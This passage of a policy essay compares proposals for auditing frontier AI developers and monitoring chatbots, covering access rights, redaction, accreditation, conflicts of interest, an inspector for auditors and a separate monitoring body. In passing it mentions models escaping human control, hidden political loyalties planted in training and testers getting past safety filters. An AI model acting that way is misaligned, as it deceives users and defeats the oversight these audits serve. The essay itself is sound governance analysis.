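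Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well that works. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the president to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models. When a review is secret, a company can advertise that it passed without its customers being able to find out what the officials tested.

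### What auditors could see and publish

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text from before the governor signed it, entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require auditors to read these materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. The FRONTIER Act has a longer list of what auditors can access, which includes staff and computer systems. The difference could matter because a developer in Illinois might argue that an interview with an engineer is not a "material". METR learned some of what it knows about Anthropic's research from such interviews.

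In Illinois, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The company decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, so an official deciding whether to sue would start with a version the company had edited. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some.

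The FRONTIER Act would handle this better by requiring a company that redacted a document to send the Commerce Department the full version. An IVO would send its assessment to the department and the company at the same time, and would have to state any limits on its access. These rules would give officials the kind of confidential access that Liam Byrne sought from Anthropic in Britain.

### Auditing a company against its own promises

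Under the Illinois Act, a framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its internal use of models. The Act does not set a minimum level of caution for any of them.

Suppose one company promises to delay a release if testers get past its filters more than once in 1,000 attempts. Another promises only to "consider" the results of such tests. Testers get past both companies' filters five times in 1,000 attempts, and both companies release their models anyway. The auditor would have to report that the first company broke its promise, but would pass the second. The first company would then have good reason to write a vaguer promise the next year, which it can do as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

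Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs and says it developed the idea, argued in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner) that disclosure laws leave companies "grading their own homework". It wants product testing that is closer to a crash test. ARI (2026) organised another letter, this time to Senate leaders, arguing that the government should set binding standards because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

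*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives the best defence of starting with companies' promises. Legislators who write detailed rules too early may lock in ineffective ones, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. To address this, California's law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence behind them. The government can then check the claims and use what it learns to write better rules. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and says it should not be the last. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, likewise called the accord "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

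Auditors who check whether a company follows its framework would also seem obliged to check its public statements, because the section of the Illinois Act they audit against also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Checking those statements is verification in the sense that Brundage and colleagues intend. A company that said its model was "not yet" past a danger threshold might have to show the auditor why that description was fair. The Act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so the auditor would also have to consider what the company knew at the time.

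The defence is persuasive if someone raises the standard as evidence comes in. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to the Commerce Department, which would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. In Illinois, the emergency management agency will recommend changes to the state's Act each year from 2029, but legislators would have to pass them. Under the accord, the companies themselves meet to agree on standards.

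A licensed verifier would avoid the problem by judging whether the safeguards are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising federal proposal to date, partly because it does not write technical standards into law. But the bill's July text defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody knows how to calculate this reliably. Two competent, honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a model is expected to save 200 lives a year through better medicine. One verifier estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the model causes a disaster that kills a million people, which means 100 expected deaths, and approves the safeguards. The other estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000, which means 1,000 expected deaths, and rejects them.

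The company would choose which verifier to hire. Fathom praises the bill for creating a competitive marketplace, and competition might well make verifiers cheaper and improve their methods. But a developer could also pick the verifier with the most optimistic estimates. To discourage leniency, the bill would revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. That gives verifiers a strong reason to list every weakness they can think of, including trivial ones. It is hard to predict whether they would be too lenient or too cautious, because disasters are rare and contracts come up for renewal much more often.

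### The harms that audits leave out

An Illinois auditor would have no reason to look for the pattern that Hall's group found in Japan, where every model recommended the same party to left-of-centre voters. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped someone's control. The FRONTIER Act's July definition is almost the same. A secret instruction that changed thousands of people's votes would meet neither definition, because changing an election result does not count as injury or property damage.

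The accord, as Mascellino describes it, mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unintentionally. Its requirement to monitor "alignment" could be interpreted to include political slant, but companies are not required to interpret it that way.

The European Code comes closer, because besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it includes "harmful manipulation", which covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations through persuasion or deception. Evaluators could measure a model's ability to persuade with experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues. But a chatbot that misleads people because a newspaper blocked its crawler is not manipulating anyone strategically, so the Code probably wouldn't cover many of the effects that a monitoring body would study.

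The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance, including how they handle risks to elections and public debate. Audits under the Act are the only binding ones that clearly cover effects on information. ChatGPT's designation extends this requirement to its search function, but most other chatbots remain outside it.

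The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, has published eight conditions for effective outside assessment. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

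The Illinois Act does fairly well on the first of these dangers, since it covers internal use and requires auditors to examine how the company is run as well as its models. It does poorly on the second, because it focuses on harms few people will experience, such as a billion-dollar cyberattack, rather than the wrong answers about voting or medicine that many already get. The third danger seems greatest under the accord, because a company could hire a friendly auditor for a narrow job, show the report only to its board and still tell customers that it has independent oversight.

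There is a reasonable case for keeping political information out of audit laws. Legislators can define deaths and property damage without much argument, but a law against biased answers would let officials decide which answers count as biased. In the United States, such a law would probably also conflict with the First Amendment, which restricts government control of speech. Lawmakers might do better to require companies to record changes to their models and share usage data, while letting independent researchers interpret the models' answers.

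### Deciding who may audit

The accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai, who runs the security assessment firm Schellman, calls this a loophole. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the safeguards it later approves. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality reviews.

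Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from such rules. Other supporters of stricter audits also have something to gain. FAR.AI, which charges companies for its work, signed ARI's letter to the Senate calling for mandatory independent auditing. The Transparency Coalition, which welcomes the new state audit laws, advised lawmakers on the bills. These interests are a better reason to be careful about the supporters' remedies than to reject their criticism, which anyone can check against the accord's terms. If regulators required accreditations that large security and accounting firms already hold, METR or Apollo might have to spend months obtaining them, while a firm with little experience of frontier models could start immediately.

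Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with several tiers and separate endorsements for different specialties. A team of biologists could qualify to test whether a model helps with dangerous viruses without proving that it can inspect a data centre. Several such teams could work together on a larger audit. The FRONTIER Act would allow this by letting verifiers subcontract part of the work while remaining responsible for all of it.

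States have begun to work out how to oversee AI auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for verifiers. AB 1405 creates a public register and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. California will have to define "audit" carefully, because a broad definition could require academics who only query chatbots from outside to register with the state before publishing a study of political bias.

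Conflict rules in the new laws cover some relationships better than others. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The engrossed text does not define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares in the company, but it is less clear whether it covers a consulting contract or $1 million worth of free model use. The auditor must also list the conflicts of everyone on the team. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring verifiers to report their funding sources and a senior official to sign a statement that the verifier is free of conflicts.

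Disclosure does not help much if people move freely between auditors and developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, so that someone who leaves OpenAI for an audit firm does not immediately audit former colleagues. The field is small, so this would be a real constraint. Dean Ball, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and an adviser on *Trust but Verify*, now works at OpenAI, and another contributor to the Carnegie report has joined Anthropic. Neither was auditing the company they joined, and such moves can spread good practice. But a two-year ban on changing sides would be hard on someone whose technical knowledge goes out of date within months. An auditing body might struggle to hire people unless it paid them during the waiting period.

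Rotating auditors limits the loyalty that builds up over years on the same job. American accounting rules require the partner who leads a company's audit to hand over after five years. The Digital Services Act bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Either limit would be too long for embedded evaluators, who work in the developer's office every day. Replacing a third of an embedded team each year would bring in people who have not grown used to the company's explanations, while keeping enough who know where the records are. Replacing the whole auditing organisation is harder because a developer may have only two or three qualified assessors to choose from.

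Assessors wrote the AI Evaluator Forum's shared standard themselves. If a developer demands the right to approve an assessor's conclusions, the assessor can point to terms that its competitors also support. This makes it harder for the developer to find another assessor who will accept weaker terms. But no public authority enforces the standard, and a new assessor that wants its first big client can ignore it.

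### Inspecting the auditors

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board reviews a selection of their audits and can fine firms or bar them from the work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final approval from the government. They hope a body outside government could change its methods as quickly as the industry does.

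Such a body would need access to the same secrets as the auditors it inspects. An inspector would check whether the evidence in the auditor's files supports the conclusion, and perhaps ask the developer to rerun some of the tests. The inspector could also look for signs of pressure, such as a "serious weakness" in a draft that became an "area for improvement" in the final report. Developers would have to let one more organisation into their systems, and it would become a target for thieves.

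Random checks like those in Gujarat would have to work differently in such a small market. The earlier illustrative budget had 18 audits a year for six developers. Suppose a small auditor did two of those audits and the board inspects four of the 18 at random. The chance that it inspects neither of the small auditor's is (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ÷ (18 × 17 × 16 × 15), or about 59%, so a careless auditor could easily go two years without an inspection. It would be safer for the board to inspect at least one audit by every firm each year and choose any others by risk, for instance after a serious incident at a company that had recently passed an audit.

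Auditors would also have a reason to be thorough if customers could sue them. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that a June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act included a liability shield for verifiers. Without some protection, few non-profits could afford to certify a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage, but full protection would remove much of the incentive to be careful. Lawmakers could protect only auditors who followed the oversight board's standards, though the board would have to exist first. This resembles the conditional safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues propose.

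The oversight board might itself become too close to the industry, because most people who understand frontier audits well enough to inspect them have worked for an auditor or a developer. If the board had to publish its inspection findings, including how often it disagreed with an auditor's conclusion, outsiders could at least see whether it was finding problems.

### One body or two

Some proposals would have a single independent organisation do outside assessments. A permanent body that both audited developers and monitored their chatbots would avoid some duplication, because both jobs require accounts on every model, a record of which version was available on which day, and statisticians who know how much answers can vary by chance.

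Combining the two kinds of evidence would also help researchers interpret their findings. When AI Watchman recorded the rise in GPT-5's refusals about abortion, for example, an auditor could have looked for the cause in OpenAI's records. A monitor might also notice odd answers that suggest a hidden loyalty and tell the auditors where to look in the training data.

The argument against having one body do both auditing and monitoring depends partly on how auditors get access. METR relies on companies' goodwill and has tried not to invite comparisons between them, but a monitoring body has to make such comparisons every week. Managers responsible for both jobs might delay publishing a table of models' political slant that would embarrass a company while they negotiated access to its unreleased model. A legal right of access would make this less likely, but companies could still choose how quickly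 to answer auditors' questions.

The skills overlap less than the equipment does. Someone who can find a weakness in a model's internal monitoring may not know how to survey voters. Large organisations can employ different specialists, as the UK AI Security Institute does, but the institute has far more money than most independent bodies.

Political attack seems to me a reasonable worry for all audits except those of weapons and cyberattacks, which have support from both parties in Congress. Measurements of political slant will anger someone whatever they find. If a monitor reports that chatbots favour the left, progressives may question its list of false claims, and conservatives may do the same if it reports the opposite. A legislator who wanted to punish the monitor could cut the whole organisation's budget, so safety audits could lose funding over a dispute about election answers. Companies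 could also use the dispute to question an unrelated finding about their security.

Two organisations could keep most of the benefits of sharing while containing these risks. The audit body would have a legal right of access, secure offices and accredited staff, and the oversight board would inspect its work. The monitoring body would run the surveys and experiments, buy access to chatbots as any customer can, and sign no confidentiality agreements with developers. It would have its own income and a board of people with different political views. Its main safeguard would be that it could publish its questions and answers so that critics could repeat the measurements. The audit body needs an official inspector more than the monitor does because audits rely on secret evidence that critics cannot check.

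The monitor and the auditor could share a small technical service that stores answers, tracks model versions and maintains the test accounts. They would also need a procedure for passing questions to each other. In the abortion case, the monitor would send the auditor the dates, the model and the topic. Within 30 days the auditor would publish one of three replies: the company made a relevant change that week, the company's records show no such change, or the company refused to provide the records. None of these would reveal a trade secret. The second reply would make a deliberate policy less likely, but it would not prove that nothing had changed, because a company's records may be incomplete.

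Some subjects would need both the auditor and the monitor. A search for hidden political loyalties needs access to training data, which only the auditor would have, and a judgement about what counts as favouring a politician, which the monitor is better placed to make. They would have to do that work together, under rules agreed before either saw the results. Two organisations would also need separate boards and managers, a significant cost if the monitor had only a dozen staff. A small monitor could begin inside a university, as AI Watchman did, and become a separate organisation once it could survive losing any one funder.
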